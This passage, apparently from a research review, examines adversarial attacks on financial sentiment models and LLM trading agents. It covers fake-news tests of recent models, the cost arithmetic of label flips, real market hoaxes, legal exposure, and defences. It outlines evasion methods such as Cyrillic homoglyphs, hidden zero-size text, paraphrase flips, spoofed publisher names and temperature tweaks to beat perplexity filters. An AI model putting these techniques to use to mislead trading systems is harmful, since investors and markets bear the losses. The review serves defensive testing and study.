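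The review also tests how three newer models react when they already own the shares. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each received 108 market snapshots three times, for 324 calls per model. In every snapshot, the model held 300 shares. The snapshots combined nine recent price changes, from a fall of 6% to a rise of 6%, with three companies and two purchase prices. Half included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

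With the report, Luna sold 77% of the time, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, usually the whole holding. Without it, Luna never traded, but DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes sold after the price had fallen, so the report did not cause every sale.

These results fill a gap left by the GPT-4o-mini experiment, in which an invented investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission changed only 29% of decisions, perhaps because an agent without shares could do little in response to bad news. The new test has no neutral report for comparison, but the researchers partly made up for this by also showing the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets.

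All three models sold every time in response to a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. Luna chose "hold" in 318 of 324 answers to two other hoaxes, the 2013 Associated Press tweet and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Of those answers, 307 included a statement that the news needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in response to those two hoaxes at least 90% of the time.

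Testing a model on old hoaxes can make it look more careful than it is. When the researchers showed Gemini the fake 2013 Associated Press tweet in its original wording, it sold only 28% of the time and identified the hoax in most of its other answers. When they replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold 96% of the time. It had probably learned about the original hoax in training, which would not help it with a new one.

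### Would a sensible person have sold?

None of these studies gave the same news to human traders, but the real hoaxes offer some evidence that people make the same mistake. The Emulex release wiped out $2.2 billion of the company's value in 16 minutes, long before language models traded shares.

Selling can even be reasonable for someone who thinks the report is probably false. Let p be the chance that it is true, L the further fall in the price if it is, and c the cost of selling by mistake and buying back. Selling is worthwhile on average if

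p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (L + c)

Wang and Saxena give 6.5% as the typical fall in a stock's price after news of a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation. Suppose that selling and buying back costs 0.2%. An investor who sees such a report before the price moves should sell if the chance that it is true exceeds 0.2 / 6.7, or about 3%.

A sensible investor might well sell at the first headline, but has much less reason to sell once the price has fallen. After a 6% fall, selling avoids a further expected loss of only about 0.5% if the report is true, but loses about 6.2% if the report is false and the price recovers before the investor buys back. Selling then makes sense only if the report is at least 93% likely to be true. This is a rough calculation, since some investigations cause much larger falls. But DeepSeek and Gemini sold after the unsourced report in every snapshot,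 including those in which the price had already fallen by 6%.

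## From a wrong score to a wrong trade

DeepSeek and Gemini sold directly in response to an unconfirmed report. But a fund that averages its scores before trading may place the same orders even if one label flips.

### One headline out of five

Suppose a company has five headlines today, with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and -0.3. The mean score is 0.40. An attacker alters the most favourable headline so that its score changes from 0.8 to -0.9, and the mean drops to 0.06. A fund that trades only on today's mean would now treat clearly good news as almost neutral.

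Many changes of this kind disappear if the fund averages over a longer period. Say it uses seven days, and each of the six earlier days scored 0.20:

without the attack: (6 × 0.20 + 0.40) / 7 ≈ 0.229

with the attack: (6 × 0.20 + 0.06) / 7 = 0.180

The attack stops a fund from buying if it requires an average above 0.20, but a fund with a threshold of 0.15 still buys.

If the attack changes one score by c, the company has n headlines that day and the fund averages over d days, the average moves by

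c / (n × d)

which is 1.7 / (5 × 7), or about 0.049, in the example. If the altered headline were the company's only news that day, the average would move by 0.243. Among 20 headlines it would move by 0.012. Small companies that rarely appear in the news are therefore easier targets than Apple or Nvidia.

The flip changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the two averages, here 0.180 and 0.229. An outsider is unlikely to know the threshold or the average, so many successful flips would not affect trading. However, the altered score stays in the average for a week. If the following days score 0.20 again, the average stays at 0.180 all week instead of 0.229. If the next day scores 0.40, the average rises to 0.209 and the fund buys one day late.

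The cost of the missed purchase depends on the size of the position and on how the share price moves. If the price falls, the fund saves money by not buying. A fund without a threshold might instead buy in proportion to the average, and the same flip would make it buy about 21% less. Every flip would affect such a fund's trades, but only slightly.

Rizvani and colleagues' simulated losses came from altering all of a company's headlines for a day, not one in five.

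### When a flip reverses the position

A long-short fund buys shares with good scores and sells short those with bad ones. Suppose it bets $100,000 on each label, and the correct label for a share is positive:

| Label the fund receives | Position | Share rises 2% | Share falls 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (correct) | Owns $100,000 | +$2,000 | -$2,000 |
| Neutral | None | $0 | $0 |
| Negative | Short $100,000 | -$2,000 | +$2,000 |

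If the share price rises, a flip to neutral costs the fund the $2,000 it would have made. A flip to negative costs it $4,000, because it also loses $2,000 on the short sale. A fund that already owns the shares has to trade twice as much to go short as to sell its holding, and it pays a fee to borrow the shares it shorts.

tommijohnsen calls polarity reversals catastrophic and argues that raw flip rates therefore understate FinGPT's advantage over FinBERT, since FinGPT's labels mostly retreat to neutral. The direction of the argument is right, but in this example a reversal is only twice as costly as a lost position. For a fund that never sells short and doesn't yet own the share, the two flips cost the same, because either way it doesn't buy.

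Over many trades, random flips can cost a fund only about as much as its scores were worth. If correct scores earn an average of 0.1% per position, removing a $100,000 position costs $100 on average and reversing it costs $200, plus trading costs. If the scores have no predictive value, as Dehkordi and colleagues found for trades placed after the market opened, reversing a position loses only the trading costs on average.

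An attacker with inside knowledge can do more damage than random label flips would. A company that rewords a profit warning knows the news is bad and that its shares will probably fall once people understand it. If the rewording flips the label from negative to positive, the fund buys just before the fall instead of selling short.

### Many systems making the same mistake

One fund's wrong order usually moves the share price very little, so an outside attacker can gain little from it. The attacker can gain more if many systems react alike, which is known as crowding. Wang and Saxena describe how an attacker could exploit crowding by selling the share short, posting false bad news, and buying the share back after trading agents have pushed the price down.

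Each false item led Wang and Saxena's agent to commit about $16,000, or 80% of its $20,000 buying power. If 10,000 accounts did the same, the orders would total $160 million, which could easily move a small company's share price. Wang and Saxena assume that agents read the same feeds and follow nearly identical instructions, but they did not measure how similar the agents in actual use are. In their tests with old hoaxes, GPT-5.6 Luna usually held its shares when DeepSeek and Gemini sold, so agents built on different models won't always act together.

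Better evidence comes from *First to “Read” the News* (Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015), which studied RavenPack, a commercial service that sent the same scores to many traders. RavenPack scores stories on the Dow Jones Newswire for sentiment and relevance to each company, and subscribers receive the scores about 300 milliseconds after the story. RavenPack later improved its software and ran the new version on old stories, so the researchers could see which ones the original version had misjudged. The two versions differed in roughly 3% of the sample, or 24,963 cases, according to the researchers' summary, *First to ‘read’ the news* (2015).

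RavenPack marked some stories as highly relevant to a company when they had little to do with it. In the first few seconds after these stories, the company's share price moved in the direction of the sentiment score, by about as much as it did after stories that really were relevant. The researchers used a five-second window because nobody can read an article and trade on it that quickly. The price began to reverse after about 30 seconds, and most of the movement had disappeared within two minutes.

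The researchers compared this with the same kind of story from before April 2009, when the service went live. The initial movement was significantly larger after traders began receiving the scores. The reversal was about the same size but not statistically significant, probably because there were few such stories.

RavenPack also made the opposite mistake, marking relevant stories as irrelevant, and prices then reacted more slowly. The share of the two-minute reaction that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points lower than for correctly marked stories, or about a tenth less than usual.

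The errors in this study concerned relevance rather than sentiment, and no attacker caused them. They resemble the homoglyph attack, which breaks the link between a headline and its company. Still, the study shows that errors in automated reading can move market prices. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that prices reacted more strongly to the scores in industries where the scores had been accurate before. An attacker would therefore gain most from fooling a service with a record of accurate scores.

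The effects were brief, and the 2018 version of *First to "Read" the News* calls the price distortions small. A trader who bought in the first five seconds could lose money because of a distortion, but an investor who waited ten minutes would hardly notice it.

### Does the attacker have to break into the feed?

Joachim Klement, who writes the blog klementoninvesting, doubts that these attacks would be easy to use against a hedge fund. He argues that funds typically give their models real Twitter data or news from official sources, so an attacker would have to break into the data feed.

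An outsider can't edit a Reuters story, which is a strong objection to experiments that edit other people's text, such as those by Leippold and Turetken and those by Rizvani and colleagues.

A company can put its own text into the feed without hacking anything, by issuing a press release. The 2018 RavenPack study found that automated scores affected prices most when the text was a press release, since press releases are timely and easy for software to interpret. The company can therefore control every word of the text that automated traders seem to react to most.

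Some companies may already have combined false publicity with their own announcements. In *Fake News in Financial Markets*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2017) found that insider trading and press releases at small and mid-sized companies coincided with fake articles about those companies. In those cases, prices reacted more strongly and later reversed more. The researchers consider this suggestive of manipulation but not proof, and they found no such pattern at large companies.

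Klement also lists Twitter among the feeds, and some funds scrape public web pages. His objection therefore applies to attackers who need to alter someone else's story, but not to those who can publish their own.

Klement worries more about unintended flips. He writes that Bloomberg's terminal now puts an AI-written summary above its news articles and that, as far as he can tell, nobody checks these summaries before publication.

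When a fund averages sentiment scores across many stories, errors caused by different journalists' habits will partly cancel out, but they may not if one language model writes thousands of summaries in the same style. For example, the model might habitually write that a net loss "fell". FinBERT tends to label that wording negative, even though a smaller loss is good news, so it would make the same mistake about one company after another.

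### What false text has done in real markets

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone deliberately fooling a sentiment model in a live market. Such an attack would be hard to detect, because funds keep their scores private and a reworded sentence looks like ordinary writing. The best-known related cases involve false news, and no one has shown that automated reading caused the price to move in any of them.

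According to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000), the Emulex hoax of August 2000 began after Mark Jakob sold 3,000 Emulex shares short at about $80 and the price rose above $113, which left him facing a loss. He emailed a fake press release to Internet Wire, a distribution company where he had recently worked, and pretended to be acting for Emulex. He claimed in it that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that its chief executive had resigned and that its reported profit was really a loss.

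Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 am. A news service ran a headline about it at 10:13, and over the next 16 minutes the price fell from about $104 to $43. Nasdaq then halted trading. The shares recovered to close that day at $105.75. Jakob made over $54,000 on his short sale and another $186,000 from the recovery, having bought shares near the bottom.

The SEC's account does not mention automated reading, and the timing also suggests that people were reacting to the news. The SEC dates the collapse from the news headline, 43 minutes after the press release, and a program that scanned press releases would presumably have reacted sooner.

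In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The tweet briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, according to *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*.

Automated reading was possible by then. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that assigned sentiment rankings to words in the news, and another that let trading programs use tweets. But Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex told Fortune that the first high-frequency firms took 15 seconds to react to the tweet, whereas most algorithms respond within milliseconds. He thinks people made the first trades and algorithms joined in once prices were falling.

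Hunsader also estimates that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, and compares the programs to lemmings. If he is right, crowding made the fall worse even though the programs were mainly following prices. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* draws no firm conclusion about the cause, because the events happened so quickly and the algorithms are secret.

A false headline on 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. It quoted the White House adviser Kevin Hassett as saying that President Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. US shares gained $2.4 trillion and lost it again in just over half an hour, as Pitcher and Simonetti (2025) report in *The false tariff headline that sent stocks on a $2 trillion ride*.

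Hassett had in fact given a noncommittal answer on television that morning. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, reconstructs what followed:

- At 10:09 am, prices began to rise.
- At 10:11, an account on X with nearly 700 followers posted the headline, which it later said trading desks had been circulating since 10:09.
- At 10:13, an account with 850,000 followers repeated it. The people running that account had decided that the headline must be credible because the market was moving.
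- CNBC and Reuters then carried the claim.
- At 10:33, CNBC reported the White House's denial.

The rise in prices therefore helped spread the false report that was driving it. Pitcher and Simonetti point to high-frequency strategies that react to headlines within seconds, but this doesn't establish that such strategies started the rise. Czopek could not find the original source of the headline. There may have been no attacker. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces the story to one person's misunderstanding of Hassett's answer.

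The episode weakens Klement's objection. Reuters and the financial news service Benzinga both carried the headline, and Benzinga later blamed posts on X, according to 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs*. A fund that trusted established news services could have received the false report without anyone breaking into its feed.

Even a post from the right official can be false. In March 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote on X that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, which the war with Iran had largely closed. The price of US crude oil fell by as much as 19%, and the White House then confirmed there had been no escort. Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, describes traders rushing to close their positions but does not mention software reading the post.

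The soda ash case in China involved AI as the writer of false news rather than as its reader. A private investor used AI tools to write false articles about a producer of soda ash, a chemical used to make glass, and the securities regulator in Sichuan announced a penalty against him in August 2026. According to *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界 (JRJ), he published four articles on 28 November 2023 claiming that a broken boiler had stopped the company's production for at least six months. Two days later he published 13 more, claiming that an earthquake had damaged its plant.

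He traded soda ash futures during this period and made 85,000 yuan. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined him 400,000 yuan. By the day after publication, the two batches of articles had only 2,061 and 6,733 views. Investors asked the company about the claims, so some people clearly read the articles, but the published account contains no evidence that software read them or that they moved the futures price.

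### False statements, and true ones aimed at software

In the United States, the main rule against this kind of fraud is Rule 10b-5, one of the provisions the SEC used against Jakob. It prohibits statements, made in connection with buying or selling securities, that are false about a material fact or mislead by leaving one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The person responsible must also have meant to deceive or have been reckless. Jakob's press release easily met these conditions. A judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison, and he had to pay about $353,000 plus a penalty of $102,642, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

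China's futures law prohibits disrupting the market by fabricating or spreading false or misleading information. The soda ash trader argued that his articles had not affected the market and that his profits had other causes. The regulator rejected both arguments and ruled that everything he had earned from futures while spreading the articles was illegal income.

In a similar case in May 2026, reported by 金融界, Beijing's regulator fined two people 200,000 and 250,000 yuan for spreading a false story about chip orders, although they had made only about 120 and 174 yuan. One of them argued that AI had generated the text, but the regulator did not accept this as a reason for leniency. The argument that only software was fooled would probably also fail for someone who posts a false report of an arrest to make trading agents sell.

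A true paraphrase is harder to judge. The company in the Turku plant example might choose the rewritten sentence only because a sentiment model labels it neutral. Every fact in the sentence is correct, and a reader can still see that sales fell. Companies are also allowed to describe their results in favourable terms, so the choice of words alone would not normally be fraud.

A prosecutor could use another part of Rule 10b-5, which prohibits schemes to defraud even if nobody makes a false statement. The prosecutor would argue that the company deceived the funds through their software. The company could reply that it gave the funds all the facts and that they chose to trade without reading them. Its case would be much weaker if investigators found a record of drafts with their sentiment scores and learned that executives had sold shares while funds were buying. Jakob and the Chinese defendants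 all spread false claims, so their cases offer little guidance on how a court would treat true claims.

Hidden text is easier to classify if it is false, because the company has still published a false statement. A Cyrillic letter in the company's name is more like a paraphrase, because everything a reader sees is true. But it is harder to defend than a paraphrase, which a company can call a matter of style, because a deliberate Cyrillic letter has no obvious purpose except to mislead software.

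## Defences and how to test them

Each defence works against only some attacks, and most slow a fund down, cost it money or make it miss real news. For example, a fund can convert a Cyrillic letter in a company's name back to a Latin one before a model reads the headline, but this does nothing against a false report of an arrest, which contains no altered characters.

### Cleaning the text

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a cleaning program that replaces Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble. It took less than a tenth of a second per headline and undid every homoglyph edit in their test, but it only replaces letters on its list. An attacker can instead use a vertical bar for the "l" in "Google" ("Goog|e"). Turning every vertical bar into an "l" would damage genuine headlines, such as one the researchers found that used a bar to separate "J.P. Morgan" from "Software". Flagging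 any word that mixes two alphabets would catch most Cyrillic swaps without a list, but it would miss the bar, which belongs to no alphabet.

A fund can try to defend against hidden text by keeping only the words a reader would see. Some extraction methods drop words that the page marks as not to be displayed, but keep words in a font of size zero or in a colour almost identical to the background. Turning the page into an image and reading the text from the image avoids all three tricks, but it is slower, and Rizvani and colleagues cite research that found it unreliable.

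### Making the score harder to move

Cleaning can't help against a paraphrase, because its words are all visible and correctly spelled. The model itself has to become less sensitive to wording, and the usual method is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model, adds the successful edits to the training data with the correct labels and trains the model again. In the notation used for attacks, with L for the model's loss, training looks for the weights that minimize

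average over texts x of: max over x' in S(x) of L(x', h(x))

The model therefore learns from the most damaging edit found for each text and not from the original alone.

Some of the closest evidence comes from lending. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, studied models that predict loan defaults partly from what borrowers write about their loans. Small changes to the text that kept its meaning could shift the predictions substantially. Adversarial training made the models more robust without making them less accurate, and it reduced the mispricing of loans. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much adversarial training would help FinBERT, because scoring news is a different task.

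Training a model on rewritten text can go wrong if the labels no longer fit. If GPT-4o turns "a loss" into "a demanding quarter" and the developer keeps the label "negative", the model learns to treat vague text as bad news. Training against synonym swaps also made Chen and colleagues' model miss more antonyms. To counter this, a developer could add sentences with reversed meanings, like those of Cioboata and Bildea, and have people check the new labels.

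A fund can also leave the model alone, have another program paraphrase each headline several times and take the majority label. Suppose that each paraphrase has an 11% chance of getting the wrong label, the top of the range estimated earlier for FinBERT, and that the errors are independent. The chance that at least three of five are wrong is

10 × 0.11³ × 0.89² + 5 × 0.11⁴ × 0.89 + 0.11⁵ ≈ 0.011

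or about 1%. But the errors are not independent. In the experiment by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, four random paraphrases produced at least one flip for 11% of sentences. If all sentences were equally fragile, 25 paraphrases would have done so for about 52%, yet the actual figure was 31%. The flips must be concentrated in a minority of sentences, where most of the five paraphrases may well be wrong, and an attacker would look for exactly those sentences. Paraphrasing also adds several calls to a language model for each headline.

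Combining different models has a similar limit, because they can fail on the same sentences. A fund could ignore any headline on which FinBERT and FinGPT disagreed, but that wouldn't help when both made the same error. The paraphrase attack's flip rates on PhraseBank were 30% for FinBERT and 22% for FinGPT, so both would fail on 6.6% of sentences if the flips were independent. The real share is probably higher, because both models struggle with figures that come without a direction word. Larger models share errors too. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten language models forecasting in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

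Rewriting sentences in a standard form before scoring them targets the weakness with figures. A program could turn "After EUR 9 million a year earlier, operating profit reached EUR 12 million" into "Operating profit rose from EUR 9 million to EUR 12 million", which FinBERT handles well. tommijohnsen objects that financial language has no standard form. That is true of most sentences, but comparisons of two figures are simple enough to standardise. The rewriting program can also make mistakes or follow an instruction planted in the text. tommijohnsen writes that Leippold and Turetken propose adversarial training, combined models and standard forms as defences, but the review gives no measured results for any of them.

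A fund could instead replace FinBERT with a larger model. This helps against some attacks, as o3's resistance to homoglyphs shows, but hidden text often worked against the same model. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena put the cost per call of leading models at 10 to 100 times that of the cheapest, and reasoning adds seconds or minutes to each decision. That delay is acceptable for a fund that trades once a day but too long for one that competes to react first.

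### Detecting altered text

A detector checks text for signs of tampering without changing the model's score. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) presents one for word swaps and misspellings. It ranks the words by their influence on the model's output, hides the top 20 one at a time and measures how far the text's embedding moves. A small neural network then uses the pattern of movements to decide whether the text has been altered. The embeddings of altered texts moved about twice as far as those of normal ones.

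Tuck and Verma tested the detector on film reviews, business reviews and a task that sorts news by topic, but not on financial sentiment. These are the ranges across datasets and models for the best way of ranking words:

| Attack | Texts classified correctly as altered or normal |
|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 89.5% to 96.8% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 85.9% to 91.9% |
| BERT-ATTACK (words that fit the context) | 75.5% to 87.0% |

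The abstract's figure of "over 85%" holds for the average but not for five of the six tests with BERT-ATTACK. The F1 score of a detector trained only on misspellings fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on BERT-ATTACK. F1 combines the share of altered texts the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

Even a detector with 90% accuracy would raise mostly false alarms in a news feed, where almost every text is genuine. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of 10,000 headlines, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of both the altered and the normal ones. It catches nine of the ten but also flags 999 normal headlines, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. If the fund drops every flagged headline, it loses about a tenth of its news.

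### A guarantee for word swaps

Neither a detector nor adversarial training proves that a better search would fail. Certified robustness does provide a proof, but only for a defined set of edits. One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing:

1. Give each word a group of words that can replace it. The group for "rose" might include "climbed" and "increased".
2. Make many copies of the headline, say 1,000, and replace every word in each copy with a random member of its group.
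3. Classify all the copies and use the most common label.
4. Calculate from that label's lead how many words an attacker could swap without changing the result.

The last step works because an attacker's swap hardly changes the random copies. Replacing "rose" with "climbed" means drawing from the group for "climbed", which contains mostly the same words. Suppose that the groups are equally large and that the groups of two interchangeable words always share at least a fraction s of their members. If the attacker swaps k words, each label's share of the vote can change by at most 1 − s^k. At worst, the leading label loses that much and the runner-up gains it. With p₁ and p₂ for their shares of the vote, the result can't change if

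p₁ − p₂ > 2 × (1 − s^k)

If s is 0.9 and the vote is 80% positive, 12% neutral and 8% negative, the lead is 0.68. For three swaps the right-hand side is 0.54, so no three swaps can change the label. For four it is 0.69, which exceeds the lead, so the guarantee no longer holds. The shares from the 1,000 copies are only estimates of the true shares, so a real program first reduces the lead to allow for sampling error. The guarantee then holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

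This defence requires 1,000 runs of the model per headline and usually lowers accuracy, because the model reads text full of random substitutions. The proof guarantees only that the label stays the same. If the list puts "rose" and "fell" in one group, which could easily happen when the groups are based on similar embeddings, the model will keep its label even when swapping one word for the other reverses the news.

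The guarantee does not cover free paraphrases, because they can add, remove and reorder words. Even the rewritten Turku sentence replaces one word, "closure", with three, "no longer operates". The guarantee does not cover false news either. An invented arrest changes the correct label, so guaranteeing the old label would not help even if the guarantee applied.

### When the attacker knows the defence

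A defence may be weak even if it performs very well against an attack designed before the defence existed, as Lu and Zhang (2026) show in *The Corroboration Illusion*. They studied programs that search the news and estimate the probability of an event, using 500 questions with known outcomes and 17.4 million news articles. Their attacker published false articles written by a language model. An attack succeeded if it moved the estimate across 50% in the intended direction. Without a defence, one false article succeeded 56% of the time and five succeeded 74% of the time.

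Lu and Zhang then tried three defences on one of the programs, first against an attacker who ignored the defence and then against one who adapted to it:

| Defence | Success, attacker ignores it | Success, attacker adapts | How the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers | 14% | 77% | Puts an accepted publisher's name on the articles |
| Make a separate estimate from each article and take the median | 18% | 52% | Publishes five articles instead of one |
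| Remove text that is too predictable | None got through | 67% | Makes the writing less predictable |

With the list of publishers in place, the attack made estimates cross 50% in 14% of cases. Estimates crossed 50% in about 12% of cases when the researchers just ran the program again, so the list had stopped the attack almost completely. Changing the publisher's name then restored the attack's full effect.

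The third defence filters articles by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each word. The false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, against 8.9 for real news, and a cut-off that rejected 5% of real articles removed every false one. When the attacker raised the temperature setting of the model that wrote them, the false articles' perplexity rose to 5.8 and the filter caught only 31% of them.

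These were small forecasting models, and sentiment scorers may respond differently. Falsely using a publisher's name is also less likely to fool a fund that buys a licensed feed than a program that collects pages from the open web. But the adaptations took almost no skill, and a test that omits them measures only how well the defence stops attackers who don't know about it.

### Checking the source and limiting the trade

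A false report of an arrest can use the same words as a true one, so a text-only filter that flags 80% of the false reports will also flag about 80% of the true ones. Wang and Saxena therefore look for evidence outside the text. For example, an agent could act only on claims that it can trace to a filing with the SEC, but it would miss every genuine story that breaks before the filing. A filing also proves only who made the claim, not that it is true.

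The agent could instead wait for a second, independent source, but independence is hard to establish in a few seconds. During the false tariff report of April 2025, CNBC and Reuters both carried a claim that was already circulating on X. Wang and Saxena did not test corroboration across separate feeds. The closest they came was their star design, which resisted false news best, but its analysts all read the same feed.

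Trading limits work even if every check of the news fails. A rule that each unconfirmed news item may move at most 10% of an account's buying power would cut the typical order in Wang and Saxena's experiment from about $16,000 to $2,000. It would also shrink the profit from acting early on true news by the same proportion, and 10,000 accounts with that limit could still place $20 million of orders at once.

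A cautious trading policy gives some protection too. Across five stocks, false news changed 70% of the trading agent's decisions on its aggressive setting, 55% on medium and 28% on conservative. The conservative setting stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent would not have traded without the false news, but it did not consistently protect the two it was about to buy.

In their review of agent designs, Wang and Saxena also simulated a market in which hundreds of agents trade the way three current models do. With 400 agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges impose after sharp price moves never started in the 300 runs with the headline. Automatic halts and fixed loss limits prevented the crash if they ran outside the language model and didn't wait for its answer. The number 400 depends on the simulated market, but keeping such limits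 outside the model is sound advice regardless, because false text can't change a fixed rule.

Human review is the slowest defence. Nobody can read thousands of headlines before the market reacts, so a fund would have to reserve review for large trades that depend on one unconfirmed item. Wang and Saxena did not measure how many attacks a reviewer would stop, and the Emulex hoax shows that people also sell before checking the news. A reviewer who sees only the displayed headline will not notice a homoglyph or a hidden phrase.

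### Why the success rates can't be ranked

A fund that wants to know which attack to defend against first might start with the published success rates. They measure different events:

| Study | Target | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leippold and Turetken | FinBERT | Label changed, same news | 30% |
| Cioboata and Bildea | FinBERT | Label unchanged, news reversed | 90.85% |
| Rizvani and colleagues, hidden text | FinBERT | Polarity reversed | 65.6% |
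| Wang and Saxena, false news | GPT-4o-mini agent | Order changed | 61.7% |

A program that called every text "positive" would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Both scores would be correct, but neither would show whether the paraphrase or the swapped word was the more dangerous attack.

An attack's success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Suppose an attack changes the labels of 30 headlines out of 100, 24 to neutral and six from positive to negative, but only four trading orders change after averaging. The success rate is 30% if every changed label counts, 6% if only changes from positive to negative count, and 4% if only changed orders count. The rate also depends on how many edits the attacker may try per text and whether the count includes texts the model had already misclassified.

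### A sound test

A test that avoids these problems would measure the undefended and the defended system on the same texts, and it would need six parts:

1. **Recent, real text.** The texts should date from after the model's training, which rules out PhraseBank for FinBERT, and people should have labelled them.
2. **Human-checked meaning.** People who have not seen the originals label the altered texts, and a flip counts only if their label matches the original one. With 200 texts and a true success rate of 10%, the result will usually be within about four percentage points of the truth. For false news, the readers instead judge whether the story is believable.
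3. **A harmless edit.** The tester makes a neutral change of the same length in the same place. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, five balanced articles moved 30% of the estimates across 50% in the upward direction, compared with 74% for five false ones, so the false content accounts for about 44 percentage points.
4. **A fixed false-alarm rate.** The tester sets every defence to block the same share of real news, say 1%, and only then compares how many attacks get through. At 5%, a filter would discard nearly 49,000 of the 973,481 news items in Kirtac's sample.
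5. **An attacker who knows the defence.** The attacker gets a copy of the defended system and the same number of attempts against each defence.
6. **Losses in money.** The tester runs the trading simulation on clean, harmlessly edited and attacked text, over several periods and sets of shares.

Wang and Saxena propose comparing defences at a fixed false-alarm rate. Their reference is the star design, which lets 9.5% of attacks succeed and raises almost no false alarms. But they measured those false alarms on ordinary feeds, so the result doesn't show whether the design would act on news of a real arrest. A test also has to include true stories that are as dramatic as the false ones. Oddly, they call a filter an improvement on the star design if it halves the attack success rate at 5% false alarms, although halving the rate from 61.7% leaves it at about 31%, roughly three times the star design's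 rate.

Tests should measure financial losses separately from changed decisions, because a changed decision often loses no money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that the median loss from a successful attack in Na and colleagues' experiments was zero. A fund that investigated only its losing trades would therefore overlook many attacks. A few large losses can still matter more than the median, so tests should also report the average and worst losses.

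### What regulators expect

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* also lists what financial regulators expected of AI models in 2025 and 2026. None of the expectations it lists mentions manipulated text, though it gives each document only a line or two, and a document may go further than its entry. They mostly concern who is responsible for a model and how closely a firm must watch it:

- US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new text, SR 26-2, leaves generative AI and AI agents outside its scope. FinBERT, which only assigns labels, would presumably still count as an ordinary model.
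- FINRA, which oversees US brokers, said in December 2025 that it expects testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI agents, and it warned of agents that exceed their users' authority.
- The European Securities and Markets Authority said in February 2026 that a firm remains fully responsible for trading algorithms it gets from others.
- Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, applies its principles to every model that informs business decisions, including AI. It amended them in April 2026.
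- Canada's banking regulator will require firms to rate each model's risk from May 2027, and the rating will determine how thoroughly they review it.

A supervisor could reasonably interpret a duty to test a model as including tests with altered headlines, but no entry on the list explicitly requires them. The older EU rules on algorithmic trading come closer to a practical defence. Since 2018 they have required a way to shut an algorithm off, checks before each order and real-time monitoring, which can limit the damage from a false story. But Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked a switch to shut off AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures.

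In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI trading could lead many firms to hold similar positions and amplify a market shock. A year later it described plans to simulate AI agents that herd under stress, as they might after a false headline.

None of the listed texts specifies what an AI trading agent must record. A firm that stores only the headline as displayed can't check it for look-alike Cyrillic letters after a bad trade. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors keep both the raw text and the page as a reader would have seen it, along with the source and the time of collection. A fund that collects its own news needs the same records.
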